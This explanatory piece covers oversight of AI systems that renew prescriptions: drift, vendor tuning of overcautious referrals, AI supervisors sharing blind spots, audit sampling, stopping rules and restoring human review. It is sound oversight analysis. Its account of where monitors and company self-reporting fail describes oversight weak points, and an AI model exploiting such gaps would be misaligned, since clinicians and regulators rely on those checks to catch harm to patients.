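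The US government is also paying for more ambitious systems. ADVOCATE, a programme of its health research agency ARPA-H, aims to build AI agents that deal with patients and manage their cardiovascular disease, and a second AI to supervise those agents. People with heart failure often need frequent dose changes and can't get appointments, so they could gain as much as the patients in the insulin trial. But their condition can worsen within days, and Utah has kept unstable patients out of its pilots for that reason.

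The supervising AI can read every case, while physicians have time for one in ten. But it may share the first AI's blind spots, particularly if developers build both on similar models or give them the same incomplete record. Human auditors would therefore need to review cases where the two AIs agree as well as cases where they disagree.

### What goes wrong after release

Staged review tests an AI on current patients and software. If either changes, the AI can lose accuracy, which is called drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm in April 2020. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital, and the alarm could no longer distinguish ordinary fevers from bacterial sepsis.

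Developers also change the software deliberately. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found many referrals overcautious. Overcautious referrals made up about 9% of all requests (31% of the 28% referred). If the AI approved these too, roughly one in nine of its renewals would be of a kind it used to refer, and its phase 1 record would not cover them. The Office has said it isn't rushing to make the AI less cautious. When a developer makes such a change, the clinic should test the new version on stored cases and return the affected patients to stage 3.

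Referral can fail too. At Doctronic's current rate, an AI that received 1,000 requests a day would send 280 of them to physicians, who would need about 47 hours to handle them at ten minutes each. Without enough staff, the patients the AI had doubts about would have to wait. The physician also needs to know why the AI stopped, what the patient said, and how many tablets are left. Someone must be responsible for the patient until the physician takes over.

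Omissions are the hardest failures to detect because nothing in the log looks wrong. If an AI never asks about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the record will show a patient with no complaints. Under Doctronic's agreement, if the AI cannot match the patient's name to the prescription, it apologises and offers an email address for technical support. A woman who changed her name when she married might give up and run out of her tablets, and an audit of issued renewals would not include her case.

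### The same number of errors in larger clusters

Unlike doctors, copies of an AI make the same mistakes as one another. Suppose 200 doctors together renew 100,000 prescriptions a year and make a serious error in 1% of them. Their errors would harm about 1,000 patients a year, or nearly three a day, for many unrelated reasons.

Now suppose an AI does the work. In nine years out of ten it makes no serious errors, but in the tenth an update introduces a flaw that harms 10% of patients. The average is still 1,000 patients harmed a year, but all 10,000 come to harm in the same year, 27 a day. Hospitals that could cope with three a day might struggle with that.

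However, a shared flaw is easier to repair. The developer can correct the software once and search the log for everyone affected, whereas a health service would have to find and change hundreds of separate habits among the 200 doctors. If monitoring exposes the flaw within a month, it harms about 830 patients instead of 10,000, and the ten-year average falls to 83 a year. Whether an AI is safer than doctors with the same average can therefore depend on how quickly someone notices the flaw.

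Having a doctor read each output doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice errors. In 2016 Britain's medicines regulator warned that software in about a third of English general practices had been miscalculating some patients' risk of heart disease since 2009. Doctors had been using the scores as advice. A single wrong score looks like a correct one, so somebody has to compare many patients to see the pattern.

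A flaw that affects 10% of patients would almost certainly show up in the first 250 reviewed cases, if reviewers could recognise it. The flaws that staged review misses tend to be rare, plausible-looking or new. Several companies may also build on the same LLM, so a patient who switches to a competitor could encounter the same mistake.

### How many cases to audit

Utah sets its audits as a percentage of renewals, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases reviewed. A 10% audit of 500 renewals covers 50 cases and has about a 60% chance of missing an error that affects one patient in 100. The same percentage of 30,000 renewals covers 3,000 cases. Auditors need to review about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error, however large the service is.

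Those 300 should be a random sample, and the auditors should record their own decision before seeing the AI's. A second, smaller sample can concentrate on likely trouble:

- anticoagulants and other drugs with which an error does most harm
- the first cases after a software update
- refusals, and requests that patients abandoned
- patients who went to hospital soon after the AI dealt with them

The clinic can use the random sample to estimate the overall error rate. The targeted sample helps it find problems sooner but overstates that rate, so the clinic should report the two results separately.

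### When to stop

A clinic should write its stopping rules before it has a reason to dispute them. Suppose it accepts a serious-error rate of 0.1% and audits 300 random cases a month. The table shows how often two possible rules would trigger if auditors recognise every serious error.

| Rule | Chance of triggering in a month if the rate is still 0.1% | Chance if the rate has risen to 1% |
|---|---|---|
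| At least one serious error | 26% | 95% |
| At least two serious errors | 4% | 80% |

Stopping everything after one error would interrupt the service needlessly about three times a year, but waiting for a second error would miss a tenfold rise in the error rate one month in five. A sensible compromise is to pause the drug involved and search the log for similar cases after the first error, and to restore review before action for everyone after the second.

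Utah has a stricter rule for Nolla. The company must report any severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. This works only if the company hears about the event. A patient who bleeds after a renewal will go to an emergency department, where staff may not know that an AI was involved. Regulators could find some of these events by matching the AI's log to hospital records, without relying on the company to report its own failures. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*) does allow outside auditors to examine patient data with names removed.

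### Who does the work when the AI stops

Restoring full review requires enough physicians to do it. Suppose an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a day and physicians audit 10% of them, spending ten minutes on each. The audits take about 17 hours a day, or two full-time physicians. Checking every case would take 167 hours, or 21 physicians. The clinic can't be relied on to restore full review if the other 19 have left or can no longer do the task.

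No clinic will pay 19 physicians to stand by in case human review has to be restored. A clinic can instead arrange for staff from other departments to help, agree with pharmacists on short emergency supplies of low-risk drugs, or limit how many patients the AI takes on. It also needs to decide which renewals to review first. With 30 hours of physicians' time a day, it could review 180 renewals, starting with patients who have two days of anticoagulant left and ending with those who have a month's supply of antihistamines.

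The clinic can test the plan by switching the AI off for a day, with notice and extra staff on call. If patients are still waiting for urgent prescriptions that evening, the clinic has given the AI more work than its staff can take back.
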